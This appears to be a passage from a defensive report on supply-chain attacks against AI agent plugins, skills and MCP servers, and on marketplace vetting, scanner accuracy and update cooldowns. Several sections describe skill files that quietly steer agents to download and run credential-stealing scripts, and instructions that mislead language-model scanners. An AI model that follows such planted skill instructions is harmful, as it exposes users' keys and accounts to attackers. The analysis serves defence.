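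A *verified namespace* would have made the impersonation easier to see. It reserves the first part of a plugin's name for someone who has proved they control an account or domain. In the MCP Registry, only the GitHub user "username" can publish names that begin with `io.github.username/`. A company can use its web domain instead, after adding a record to the domain's settings or a file to its website. npm has similar scopes, such as `@company/`, but also gives plain names like `postmark-mcp` to whoever claims them first.

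Users would still have to notice that a server's name lacked Postmark's domain. The developer could also have built a following under their own verified name, then added the same line. Two-factor login wouldn't have stopped that release either, because the person logging in owned the package.

### Skills that were clean until they became popular

Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documents a case in which the publisher clearly planned the change. The target was Paperclip, a popular AI tool that its makers distribute with a set of skills.

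On 2 July 2026 the attacker created a GitHub organisation called getpaperclipai to imitate the real one, paperclipai, and copied the entire project into it. By 5 July skills.sh, a site that indexes skills on GitHub, was listing the copies, and one already showed 2,264 installs. The skill files were still identical to the originals.

On 11 July the attacker added the same harmful setup guide to seven folders. Agents following the guide would download a script, run it and delete it. The script searched more than 100 locations for SSH keys, cloud logins, npm tokens and other credentials, and sent what it found to the attacker.

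Someone reading the main skill files would have found ordinary instructions. These files sent the agent to the setup guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, and several skills led to the guide through another skill. The text also called the attacker's copy the "only supported" source and warned agents against the genuine npm package. This method exploits a normal feature of skills, which split long instructions into files so that the agent can read each one only when needed.

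Because skills.sh points to repositories and doesn't store reviewed copies, the listings and their install counts remained after the change. The counts totaled 1.7 million by 1 August, when Zenity found the skills. Several skills had close to 300,000 installs each, which suggests that many installs added the whole set and that the site counted each skill separately.

The six skills had a combined install count of 46,600 on the day they turned malicious, so most of the 1.7 million installs probably came later. The clean period seems to have mattered mainly because it helped the skills rise in the rankings. Most people who installed them would have received the harmful guide in their first copy, not in an update.

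The attacker may have intended to repeat the method, since The Next Web reports that Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names reserved for future attacks. A namespace check wouldn't have stopped these skills, because the attacker owned getpaperclipai. It could have helped only users who knew the real organisation was called paperclipai.

### Buying a plugin and its users

Attackers can also buy an established plugin. The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension that saved memory by suspending idle tabs, had about two million users when its maintainer sold it in June 2020 without naming the buyer. Later releases could run scripts from an outside server. In February 2021 Google removed the extension as malware and disabled the installed copies.

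Login checks don't catch the sale of a plugin, because the buyer is its legitimate owner. A store could announce the new owner and pause automatic updates until each user agrees to continue. Sellers could avoid this by handing over the whole account instead of transferring the plugin. If a tool server is registered under a GitHub username, selling the account would leave the verified name unchanged.

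### Stolen accounts

Cyberhaven, which sells data-protection software, lost control of its Chrome extension in December 2024. The extension had about 400,000 users. An employee received an email that posed as a warning from Google about a breach of store rules. A link in the email led to Google's real authorisation page, where the employee gave an app called "Privacy Policy Extension" permission to manage the company's extension. The attacker used that permission to publish a version that stole login data and mainly targeted Facebook advertising accounts.

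The employee had two-factor login switched on, but the attacker never needed to log in. Google's system correctly recorded that an authorised person had granted access to an app. Stopping this kind of attack requires limiting which apps can receive publishing rights, or asking for a second confirmation when a new release goes out.

Two-factor login failed for a different reason at npm in September 2025. An attacker emailed the maintainer of debug and chalk from npmjs.help, a domain imitating npm's, and asked the maintainer to renew the account's two-factor settings. The maintainer typed a password and a one-time code into a fake site, and the attacker used both before the code expired. This gave the attacker control of the 18 packages that Stacklok later traced to the official MCP SDK's dependencies. The malicious code redirected cryptocurrency payments made in web pages, so it probably did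 nothing in most tool servers.

A one-time code is a short number that the user's phone and the website each calculate from a shared secret and the current time. The user can type it into any site, including a fake one. A *passkey* or hardware security key instead signs a message that includes the address of the site open in the browser. A signature made for npmjs.help doesn't work on npmjs.com, so this kind of phishing fails even if the user is fooled.

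Phishers also need publishers' email addresses. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Matters* that ClawHub's API returned the email address behind each publisher's GitHub account, although ClawHub's website didn't display it and GitHub profiles hide it by default.

Among the markets in the same study, ClawHub and SkillsDirectory require a GitHub login to publish. skills.sh requires no login. It adds a skill when somebody installs it using the site's command-line tool with usage reporting turned on. For those skills, the only publisher check is the security of the author's GitHub account.

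Attackers do get into such accounts. In the campaign of "improved" coding skills, AIR Security counted 20 compromised repositories that belonged to legitimate developers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026). These repositories were a small part of the campaign.

### Stolen tokens and trusted publishing

A *publishing token* is a string of characters that lets a program upload releases without a person logging in. Developers often store one on their computers or in an automated build system. Anyone who copies it can usually publish releases until it expires or the owner cancels it. Two-factor login may not prevent this, because many tokens exist so that programs can skip that step.

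The Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm in September 2025. When a developer installed an infected package, its install script searched the computer for credentials. If the script found an npm token, it published infected versions of other packages the developer maintained, and the worm then spread to people who installed those. npm removed more than 500 compromised packages.

A second wave in November 2025 infected several hundred packages, some of them made for agents. These included mcp-use, a toolkit for building agents and tool servers, and the MCP server of Postman, an API-testing company unrelated to Postmark. These were the publishers' genuine packages, so a user who checked the name would still have installed the worm.

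Skills are exposed to the same attacks through the software they install. As *skills registry threat models* (2026) points out, one skill can trigger installations from several package registries, based on a list the user never read. A skill market is therefore exposed to takeovers in every registry its skills use.

*Trusted publishing* removes the stored token. npm and PyPI both offer it, and it works like this for a project that builds its releases on GitHub:

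1. The package's owner tells the registry which repository and which automated workflow may publish.
2. When that workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement that identifies the repository and workflow.
3. The registry checks the signature and compares the statement with the owner's settings.
4. If they match, the registry issues a credential that works only for a short time, and the workflow uploads the release.

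On PyPI the credential lasts 15 minutes, so a worm that copies an old one from a build log can't use it. A worm that searches a developer's laptop finds no publishing token. The signed statement uses the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard, so technical reports often call this method "publishing through OIDC".

The axios compromise shows how a project can use trusted publishing and still be exposed. axios is one of the most widely used JavaScript libraries for making web requests. In March 2026, attackers took over its main maintainer's computer after an elaborate approach involving a fake company, then published two versions that installed a remote-access program. The project normally released its current series through trusted publishing, but npm still accepted releases made with the maintainer's own credentials, which the attackers used.

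Adding a safer way to publish therefore helps little until the owner turns off the old one. npm lets package owners refuse tokens. In December 2025 it also cancelled its older tokens, which never expired, and it now limits new publishing tokens to 90 days. The limit helps against old tokens forgotten in a file, but it doesn't stop a worm that uses each token within minutes.

### Abandoned names and repositories

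Attackers can take over some packages without stealing a login, by registering a name the owner has given up. The maintainer of ctx, a Python package, had let the domain behind their email address expire. In 2022 an attacker registered it, received the password-reset email for the maintainer's PyPI account and published versions of ctx that stole credentials.

Skill markets have a similar weakness when they link to GitHub. When a user changes their GitHub username, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one, so existing links still work. But someone else can then register the old username and create a repository with the same name as the original. The redirect then stops, and anyone who follows the old link gets the new owner's files.

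GitHub permanently retires the names of repositories that had enough downloads before the change, which protects popular projects. To find repositories without this protection, Holzbauer and colleagues registered abandoned usernames and entered the old repository names in GitHub's creation form, without completing the last step. They found seven repositories open to takeover, with 121 skills between them:

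| Market | Vulnerable repositories | Skills affected | Most stars on one repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| skills.sh | 5 | 77 | 48 |
| SkillsDirectory | 2 | 44 | 159 |

These skills are about 0.1% of each market's listings. Those on skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, though one had 2,032. The number of vulnerable skills is probably higher, because the researchers had to register accounts by hand and so tested only repositories with at least five stars. They registered the usernames as a test and have kept them so that no one else can use them. They report no attack on these repositories.

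AIR Security gives a much larger figure, saying that 925 skills were "hijacked out from under their maintainers" through the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR doesn't say in its summary whether criminals or its own researchers took over the skills. In an earlier experiment, it built a malicious skill and gained control of more than 26,000 agents, so the 134,000 may also describe a demonstration. The figure is best treated as the company's estimate of exposure rather than a count of victims.

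Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that markets store and serve a fixed copy of each skill, as ClawHub does. A reclaimed repository then has no effect on skills already in the market. Naming an exact commit gives similar protection if the host checks that it received that commit. The agents affected by Plugin4Shell did not check this.

If a registry verifies a namespace only by checking that somebody can log in with the matching GitHub username, it will accept a newcomer who registered that username after the first owner gave it up. GitHub also gives each account a number that it never reuses. PyPI records this number for trusted publishers, so a newcomer with an old username can't publish the previous owner's packages.

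### Compromised build systems

Most large projects use an automated build system to test, package and publish their code. Anyone who can run code inside that system may be able to change a release or steal the project's publishing credentials, even if every maintainer's account is secure.

In March 2026, attackers took over the releases of LiteLLM, a Python library that gives programs a common way to use models from different companies. They had first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran. The altered scanner stole LiteLLM's publishing token, which the attackers used to upload two malicious versions to PyPI. The malicious code in one version ran whenever Python started on the computer, even if no program used LiteLLM.

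An engineer discovered malware in a new version of LiteLLM while using an agent plugin, a tool server in Cursor that depended on the package. The launcher had fetched the new version automatically. A mistake in the malware made it start copies of itself until the computer ran out of memory, which led the engineer to investigate.

With trusted publishing, LiteLLM's build system would not have held a permanent token. But if the scanner had run in the same job as the upload, it could have requested a short-lived credential. Projects can reduce this risk by publishing from a separate job that runs as little outside code as possible.

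Attackers can also send their code to build systems through *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a project. Many projects test pull requests automatically, and a badly configured workflow gives the submitted code access to the project's secrets. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that attackers trying to steal cloud credentials this way used 4,837 stolen GitHub accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories. Many of those repositories probably had no vulnerable workflow.

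### What an attestation proves

A *provenance attestation* is a signed statement of which source code and build system produced a package. The build system records the package's hash, repository, commit and workflow, and signs the record with a key that the maintainer doesn't hold. Anyone who downloads the package can check that its hash matches the one in the attestation. An attacker who uploads a package from their own computer can't produce an attestation that names the project's official workflow.

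This would have been a useful warning in the axios case, because the malicious releases lacked the attestations that normally accompanied the current series. It protects users only if their installer checks for it. The package manager pnpm can be set to refuse a new version whose evidence of origin is weaker than that of earlier versions. Without such a rule, an installer may ignore a missing attestation, since many legitimate packages have never had one.

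In May 2026 attackers published malicious packages with valid attestations. Their target was TanStack, a family of popular JavaScript libraries for web applications, which used trusted publishing. The attack went through several steps:

1. The attackers opened a pull request, and one of TanStack's workflows ran code from it.
2. That code put altered files into a cache that the release workflow also used.
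3. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the altered files, which gave the attackers a program inside the official build.
4. The program took the workflow's short-lived publishing credential from the computer's memory and uploaded malicious versions of 42 packages.

The attackers did not steal a password or stored token, but npm accepted their releases because the credential was real. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository and release workflow. A user who checked them would have learned that the packages came from TanStack's build system and might have wrongly concluded that they were safe.

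An attestation can be accurate about the workflow and still mislead a reader about the code. The attacker behind the cloned Paperclip skills also published a package called paperclip-ai on PyPI. Its public repository contained a harmless-looking program, but Zenity found that the workflow ignored this code and instead downloaded finished files that the attacker had uploaded by hand, then sent them to PyPI through trusted publishing. PyPI could confirm which workflow had published the package, but to discover the mismatch, someone had to read the workflow or rebuild the program from its source and compare the results.

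Provenance therefore shows where a package came from, but not what its publisher intends. If postmark-mcp's developer had used attestations, version 1.0.16 could still have carried a valid one pointing to the commit with the added line. The change would at least have been public and easy to find, which helps reviewers somewhat and mildly deters publishers who use their real names.

### The Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace

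On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace for editor extensions began serving a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. OpenSourceMalware's *Trojanized Claude Code Extension Plants an SSH Backdoor* (2026) found that the attacker had inserted a 66-line program ahead of the genuine code and left the rest of the extension unchanged.

The added program tried to give the attacker a permanent way to log in. Cursor's *Security notice* explains that this usually failed because it needed administrator rights that the extension didn't have on most computers. The extension still sent details about the computer to the attacker and installed scripts that kept running in the background.

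OpenSourceMalware initially reported that somebody had published the extension on Open VSX, the store that supplies extensions to Cursor's marketplace. It wrongly suspected a compromised Anthropic employee or some other publishing failure, though it said it didn't yet know. The suspicion was reasonable because the extension had Anthropic's name and a plausible version number.

Two weeks later, Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traced the attack to the company's own systems:

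1. Cursor had given an access key to Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it, and Fireworks exposed the key.
2. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025. A small number contained credentials that Cursor hadn't removed.
3. Those credentials opened some of Cursor's business tools, where the attacker found archived source code and more credentials.
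4. One of these let the attacker write files directly to the cache from which the marketplace served extensions.

The attacker replaced the files at the last stage before users downloaded them, so Anthropic never published the malicious versions and Open VSX never held them. Cursor says that at most 5,000 users requested the affected files during the roughly 11 hours they were available. The number harmed is probably lower, because the login step failed.

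No check on Anthropic's account could have prevented this, even if its staff had used passkeys and trusted publishing for every release. The extension's verified name would have made the false copy more convincing. The editor has to check the file after downloading it. If the publisher or the original store signs each release, the editor can refuse to install a file whose signature doesn't match. Someone who controls only the cache can't forge that signature, provided the signing key is kept elsewhere.

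Cursor has since replaced the exposed credentials and rebuilt the marketplace. Where its suppliers allow it, Cursor has also restricted the networks from which credentials work. This restriction might have stopped the attack at several points, because each step relied on a credential that worked for someone outside the company.

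## How marketplaces vet plugins and what they miss

Knowing who published a plugin doesn't show that it is safe, so many marketplaces also examine the plugin itself. There are seven main kinds of check, and no major marketplace appears to perform them all.

| Check | What it can reveal | Marketplaces that do it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Whether the publisher has an established or paid account | Chrome Web Store, ClawHub, MCP Registry |
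| Name | Whether the plugin imitates another | MCP Registry, VS Code Marketplace, Open VSX |
| Static scan | Known malware and suspicious patterns in the files | VS Code Marketplace, Open VSX, ClawHub |
| Review by a language model | What the code and instructions would do together | ClawHub |
| Test run in isolation | What the plugin does during the test | VS Code Marketplace |
| Human review | Whether the behaviour fits the stated purpose | Chrome Web Store for some extensions, Claude Code's official marketplace |
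| Review of updates | Whether a later version has become harmful | Chrome Web Store, VS Code Marketplace, ClawHub |

The MCP Registry performs only the first two checks. Cursor's internal review and Anthropic's automatic screening of community plugins may include several of them. The Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, announced in early 2026 that it would start checking extensions before publication for imitated names, leaked credentials and known malicious patterns.

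### From account checks to rescanning

Account checks mainly make it harder to open many accounts. Chrome developers need a Google account and pay a one-time fee of $5, according to the developer rxliuli in *Browser Extension Dev* (2026). A fee like this would have done little to protect ClawHub, where one account published hundreds of malicious skills.

Name checks catch crude imitations. *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) warns that attackers can submit servers to central registries under names that closely resemble those of real servers. A registry can reject "clawhubb" by comparing it with existing names, but it won't stop a malicious weather tool with an original name this way.

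A static scan reads a plugin's files without running them. It is fast, and the scanner in *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) can process 142 skills a second. Some scanners compare files with known malware, while others look for patterns such as a command that downloads and runs a program. Legitimate installers use the same commands, which causes false alarms.

A language model can consider what a suspicious command is for. In February 2026 VirusTotal began using Google's Gemini 3 Flash to read whole skill packages. The model flagged the fake Yahoo Finance tool that no antivirus engine had caught, because the setup steps required users to download and run a program from an untrusted source. However, the attacker writes the text the model reads, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *MALSKILLS* that hidden instructions or innocent-sounding descriptions can mislead the model.

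A test run shows what a plugin does, but only under the conditions of the test. Some malicious programs detect when they are on a test machine and do nothing harmful there.

Human review is slower. Google completes most reviews of Chrome extensions within a few days, but some take several weeks. It also periodically re-examines published extensions, because attackers' methods and its own policies change.

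Google lets one narrow kind of update skip review. Some extensions filter web traffic using lists of rules that the browser applies. According to Google's *Skip review for eligible changes*, developers of these extensions can publish new rules within minutes if they change nothing else and Google considers that type of rule safe. The browser limits what such a rule can do, but a similar exception for a skill's text would be dangerous because one changed sentence can redirect the agent.

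### OX Security's test of 11 marketplaces

OX Security, which sells software security products, tested whether MCP marketplaces examine submissions. It uploaded a harmless proof-of-concept server to 11 marketplaces, with a launch command as the payload. As bdtechtalks explains in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, a host runs this command even if no working tool server starts, so a malicious listing doesn't need a working server.

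OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that nine of the 11 marketplaces tested published the listing without a security review, including the popular sites LobeHub and Cursor Directory. GitHub's managed registry, which is separate from the official MCP Registry, rejected it. The marketplace for the coding agent Cline did not respond.

The marketplace test is good evidence that many MCP marketplaces published submissions unchecked in early 2026. It is weaker evidence of how well other marketplaces review submissions, because GitHub's one rejection doesn't show that it would catch a better-disguised server. OX Security's much larger figures, such as 150 million downloads, concern a weakness it reported in how MCP starts local programs, not the marketplace test.

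### What scanners catch

Three measures describe a scanner's accuracy. *Recall* is the share of malicious plugins it flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless plugins it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged plugins that are malicious.

The largest comparison comes from Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, who tested nine skill scanners in 12 configurations. They used 3,944 malicious skills, of which 703 were real skills from ClawHub and 27 came from the scanners' own test files. A language model generated the other 3,214 from known attacks, and the researchers kept only those that passed a test in an isolated agent. They also used 4,000 harmless skills, the most downloaded on ClawHub. The table shows five of the configurations:

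| Scanner | Recall, all 3,944 malicious skills | Recall, the 703 real ones | False alarms, 4,000 harmless skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | At least 92% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model | 86.6% | 74.0% | 15.5% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 2.1% |
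| VirusTotal's antivirus engines | 21.6% | 87.9% | 0.1% |

The three scanners that use a language model caught most of the attacks but also flagged hundreds of harmless skills. Many of those skills had legitimate reasons to install helper programs, run commands or request access tokens. VirusTotal's false-alarm rate of 0.1% is probably an underestimate. The harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which uses VirusTotal, so the sample probably excluded skills that VirusTotal would have flagged wrongly.

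The gap between the two recall columns shows why past attacks are a poor test on their own. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 real malicious skills, and 607 used a fake prerequisite. VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the 609 real skills that delivered malware, but only 3 of the 33 that stole credentials. A marketplace that tested VirusTotal only on real attacks might conclude that it needed few other checks.

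Attacks written as instructions were harder for most scanners to catch. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of the attacks that relied on malicious code but 74.8% of those that relied on instructions. In the results from Guo, Jia and colleagues, Sentry's scanner caught 97.6% of the instruction attacks, which contradicts the claim in their abstract that the strongest detector "collapses" on them. The scanner's main weakness is false alarms. Some of the generated instruction attacks may have been unusually easy to recognise, because the researchers kept those that the test agent noticed and refused.

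Chen and colleagues measured what a static scan can do without a language model. They tested their scanner on 2,000 harmless skills and 266 malicious ones that they had made themselves. It caught 62% of the malicious skills with a precision of 63%, which implies about 96 false alarms, or 4.8% of the harmless skills. The results varied greatly by type of attack:

| Attack | Caught |
|---|---|
| Sending data to an outside server | 26 of 28 |
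| Running a remote script | 8 of 29 |
| Instructions that manipulate the agent | 5 of 12 |
| Destroying files or damaging their permissions | 0 of 11 |

Code that deletes a user's projects folder looks much like code that cleans up temporary files. A scanner can't identify the harmful code without information about what the user wants to keep.

Chen and colleagues suggest using the fast scanner to choose which skills a language model should read. They estimate this would cost about 50 times less than having the model read every skill. At the threshold they tested, though, the scanner missed 38% of attacks. Those attacks would never reach the model, so the combined system could catch at most 62%.

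The scanner from Wang and colleagues traces how data moves between a skill's instructions, settings and scripts. On 100 malicious and 100 popular harmless skills from ClawHub, it caught 92 of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 5 of the harmless ones. These figures depend on the language model the scanner uses. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite instead of GPT-5.3-Codex, it caught 95 malicious skills but wrongly flagged 24 harmless ones.

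The researchers then scanned 150,108 skills from seven markets. The scanner flagged 620, and manual review confirmed that 400 were malicious. Its precision was 65%, compared with 95% on the balanced test set. ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory, which all say they check skills for security, accounted for 262 of the 400. This suggests that their checks missed many attacks. However, the ClawHub collection drew partly on an archive, so some of its 230 malicious skills may date from before ClawHub began scanning.

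Newer scanners have not closed the gap. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that uses a small language model that can run locally. It had an F1 score of 0.905 on MalSkillBench, slightly above the best score in the original comparison, 0.886, but scored 0.807 on a set of confirmed malicious skills from real markets. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect scanner scores 1.

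Scanners that look for accidental weaknesses in tool servers also raise many false alarms. To measure this in the registry census, Kraishan checked 414 results by hand, of which 294 were alarms and 120 were files that the scanner had passed. Overall precision was 0.56, but it varied by class of weakness:

| Weakness | Precision |
|---|---|
| Dependency without a fixed version | 0.93 |
| Passing a caller's login token to another service | 0.79 |
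| Network access without a login | 0.71 |
| Fetching web addresses without checking them | 0.71 |
| Careless handling of secrets | 0.38 |
| Overly broad permissions | 0.24 |
| Letting outside text run as a command | 0.17 |

The scanner did best when one line of code was enough to identify the problem, such as a missing version number, and worst when the danger depended on what the program later did with a value. The share of servers that appeared to let outside text run as a command fell from 1.06% to 0.18% after correction. Kraishan sampled 42 alarms from each class regardless of how common the class was, so the overall precision doesn't show how likely a typical alarm is to be correct. One person did all the labelling.

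### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate scanner can raise mostly false alarms if few plugins are malicious. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. Suppose a marketplace scanned that collection with a tool that catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

- Correct alarms: 0.95 × 157 ≈ 149
- False alarms: 0.01 × 98,223 ≈ 982
- Precision: 149 ÷ 1,131 ≈ 13%

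At the rates in *MalSkillBench*, Sentry's scanner would raise about 23,000 false alarms and miss about eight malicious skills. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct. For half of them to be correct, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.15%.

The 157 is a lower bound, because Liu and colleagues missed some attacks, and a higher share of malicious skills would make the alarms more reliable. The table applies the same imaginary scanner to other estimates:

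| Collection | Malicious share | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, confirmed skills only | 0.16% | 13% |
| Liu and colleagues, lowest corrected estimate | 0.24% | 19% |
| Liu and colleagues, highest corrected estimate | 4.2% | 81% |
| ClawHub during the mass uploads, as counted by Koi | 11.9% | 93% |

A marketplace could therefore reasonably block every flagged skill during a wave of attacks, then return to checking them by hand when the wave ends. In ordinary times, blocking every flagged skill would mostly affect honest publishers, and displaying warnings instead would teach users that most warnings are wrong.

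Checking alarms by hand seems feasible if the scanner raises few false ones. By early 2026 the major skill markets were receiving more than 500 submissions a day, according to Guo, Jia and colleagues. At that volume, a scanner with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about five false alarms a day, while Sentry, at 23.4%, would raise about 117. Scanning updates as well would increase both numbers.

### What a one-time review can't see

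A review covers only the files the publisher submitted and, if the marketplace runs them, what they do during the test. Three kinds of attack exploit these limits.

**Harmful behaviour can start after vetting.** A program may wait for a certain date, a message from its publisher or a particular kind of user. Liu and colleagues ran each suspicious skill only briefly, so they would have missed anything that started afterwards. Longer tests help, but no test can reproduce every user's computer. Scanning the same files again helps only if the scanner has improved or someone has learned something new about the publisher.

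**A plugin can fetch its harmful part after installation.** The reviewer sees the address the plugin will fetch from, and the publisher can change what that address delivers without submitting an update. Guo, Jia and colleagues describe a real skill called `project-init` that added a command to the agent's settings. After the skill ran once, every later session fetched and ran code from the attacker, even if the user never used the skill again. Deleting the skill's folder wouldn't remove that command.

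**The attack can consist of ordinary instructions.** Wang and colleagues give the example of a skill that claims to diagnose connection problems:

1. The instructions tell the agent to collect files for a diagnostic report.
2. A settings file adds the user's cloud credentials to the report.
3. A script uploads the report to a server.

Each step could appear in a legitimate support tool. The reviewer has to read the three files together and decide whether a connection test needs those credentials.

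Attackers who hide instructions risk having the agent ignore them. In *MalSkillBench*, 89.7% of the generated instruction attacks passed the researchers' test when the whole skill was written around the attack, compared with 62.5% when the instructions were in comments or invisible characters. Attacks aimed at the agent's own goals and rules seem rare so far, found in 12 of the 703 real skills. The true share may be higher, because the researchers started from attacks that someone had already noticed.

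When vetting fails, the agent itself may detect the attack. Chen and colleagues ran malicious skills in a container with a fake credential. Claude Opus 4.6 leaked it in 1 of 150 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12 of 236. The two models faced different sets of attacks, and newer models have since replaced both, so the comparison is only a rough guide. A marketplace also can't rely on this defence if its users choose their own models.

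### Popularity as a substitute for review

Many people choose plugins by their GitHub stars, which users give to projects to show approval. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's stars and the number of weaknesses the scanner reported (ρ = 0.008, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The rate of serious findings was highest in the second-least popular tenth of servers, at 18.6%, and lowest in the most popular tenth, at 7.5%, with no clear pattern in between.

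Among servers of the same size and age, those with 1,000 stars have about a fifth the odds of a serious finding as those with no stars. But popular servers usually have more code, which means more findings. Stars, code size, age and the other visible features together explained only about 5% of the variation.

These results concern accidental weaknesses, so they don't show whether popular servers are less likely to be malicious. Stars also can't help much in judging most of the registry, since the median server has one star. Google doesn't verify that reviews of Chrome extensions are authentic, so their ratings may be unreliable too.

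## How long to wait before installing an update

Waiting a few days to install an update gives other people time to find and remove a malicious release, but it also leaves any known flaw unfixed for those days. A *cooldown* is a deliberate wait of this kind, unlike the months of delay described earlier. With a cooldown, the installer ignores releases younger than a set age.

### Weighing the two risks

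Suppose a user waits d days before installing each release. The expected loss in a year is roughly:

L(d) = m × S(d) × A + v × h × d × B

- m is the number of malicious releases a year that would reach the user without a wait.
- S(d) is the chance that a malicious release is still available d days after publication.
- A is the loss from installing one.
- v is the number of security fixes a year that the user needs.
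- h is the chance, on each day of delay, that someone exploits the unfixed flaw.
- B is the loss from that attack.

If malicious releases disappear at a steady rate, S(d) = exp(−d/τ), where τ is their average lifetime in days. Waiting longer pays as long as the risk it removes is larger than the risk it adds. The two are equal when:

(m × A / τ) × exp(−d/τ) = v × h × B

Solving for d gives the best wait, τ × ln(m × A / (τ × v × h × B)), or zero if that is negative.

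Take τ = 1 day, m = 0.02, v = 2, h = 0.001 and A = B. The best wait is then ln(10), or 2.3 days. If attackers exploit flaws ten times as readily, so that h = 0.01, it is zero. These inputs are illustrative, not measurements. Because A = B, the loss can be expressed as a number of harmful incidents per 1,000 users a year:

| Wait | h = 0.001 | h = 0.01 | Security fixes exempt from the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
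| None | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 day | 9.4 | 27.4 | 7.4 |
| 2.3 days | 6.6 | 48.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 days | 7.0 | 61.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 days | 14.0 | 140.0 | Under 0.1 |

With h = 0.001, the exact length of the wait matters little. Waiting three days is nearly as good as waiting 2.3, and any wait shorter than about ten days is better than none. With h = 0.01, even a one-day wait is worse than none.

Exempting security fixes from the wait removes the second half of the formula, so a longer wait always lowers the risk and delays only features and ordinary bug fixes. The exemption therefore matters more than the choice between three days and seven. Dependabot and a similar bot, Renovate, skip the cooldown for security updates by default, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). With pip and uv, the user has to override it by hand.

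A tool can let a fix through early only if it can identify the release as a fix, so in practice the exemption is incomplete. If the tool missed 43% of fixes, the share that went unannounced in Hasan and colleagues' Maven study, v would fall from 2 to 0.86. The best wait would then rise from 2.3 to 3.1 days with h = 0.001, and from zero to about 20 hours with h = 0.01.

### How long malicious releases last

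Willison (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, credits William Woodruff with naming the practice. Woodruff examined ten supply chain attacks and found that in eight of them the attackers had less than a week before they were stopped. Waiting 14 days to install updates would have protected users from nine of the ten. The exception was the backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, which took about five weeks to discover.

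GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, a larger but less detailed review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, supports a short wait. It names four packages, including axios, whose malicious versions disappeared within hours. It concludes that a cooldown could have filtered out most of these short-lived releases, but doesn't say how many of the 21 that would be. GitHub has since made Dependabot wait three days by default before proposing a version update, as Willison noted on 14 July 2026.

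The most precise figures come from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which reconstructed 12 attacks on npm and PyPI that used a maintainer's stolen account or token. The attackers published 41 malicious releases, which stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day cooldown would have blocked 36 of them, and a seven-day cooldown would have blocked 40. Apart from one release with no known removal time, none stayed online for more than 2.5 days, so a three-day cooldown would have blocked as many as a seven-day one.

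These lifetimes don't fit the exponential curve. A median of 3.1 hours implies a τ of about 4.5 hours, and at that rate fewer than 1% of releases would survive a day. In fact 12% did. Most malicious releases disappear very quickly, but a few last much longer. Using the observed shares instead of the curve, and keeping the other illustrative inputs, gives these incidents per 1,000 users a year:

| Wait | Security fixes delayed too (h = 0.001) | Security fixes exempt |
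|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 days | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 days | 14.5 | 0.5 |

One day is therefore better for users whose tool delays every update, and three days is better for those whose tool lets fixes through. The sample is small, however. The five releases that lasted more than one day came from only two attacks, so one more attack that was discovered slowly could change the ranking.

The sample also contains only attacks that somebody found and wrote about, mostly on popular packages. Attacks on obscure packages can last far longer. *CHASE* (2026) cites a package that stole cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 until its discovery in November 2024, with 37,100 downloads. An older study of supply chain attacks reported a mean of 209 days before removal. The mean could be that high even if the median were a few hours, if some packages go unnoticed for years, but no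 practical cooldown would stop those packages.

Registry response times can also understate exposure. PyPI (2025) says its staff handled 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within 24, but these times exclude the period between upload and report. In the LiteLLM attack, the first report arrived 79 minutes after the upload and PyPI took about another 72 minutes to block the release, so about half of the exposure came before the first report.

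Checking provenance could catch some of the releases that outlast a cooldown. All five of Santos-Grueiro's slow cases lacked evidence of origin that earlier releases of the same package had carried, so pnpm's optional rule against weaker evidence would have blocked them. Together, the rule and a one-day cooldown would have stopped all 41 releases. But in 15 of the 17 cases the rule flagged, attackers could have passed it by adding their own evidence. The rule also blocks some legitimate releases. For example, it blocks a security fix for semver, a library that many build tools use, because a maintainer published the fix by hand.

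### What projects have chosen

Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release. A company with thousands of dependencies could easily do this without updating everything on the first day, but one malicious dependency is enough to compromise it.

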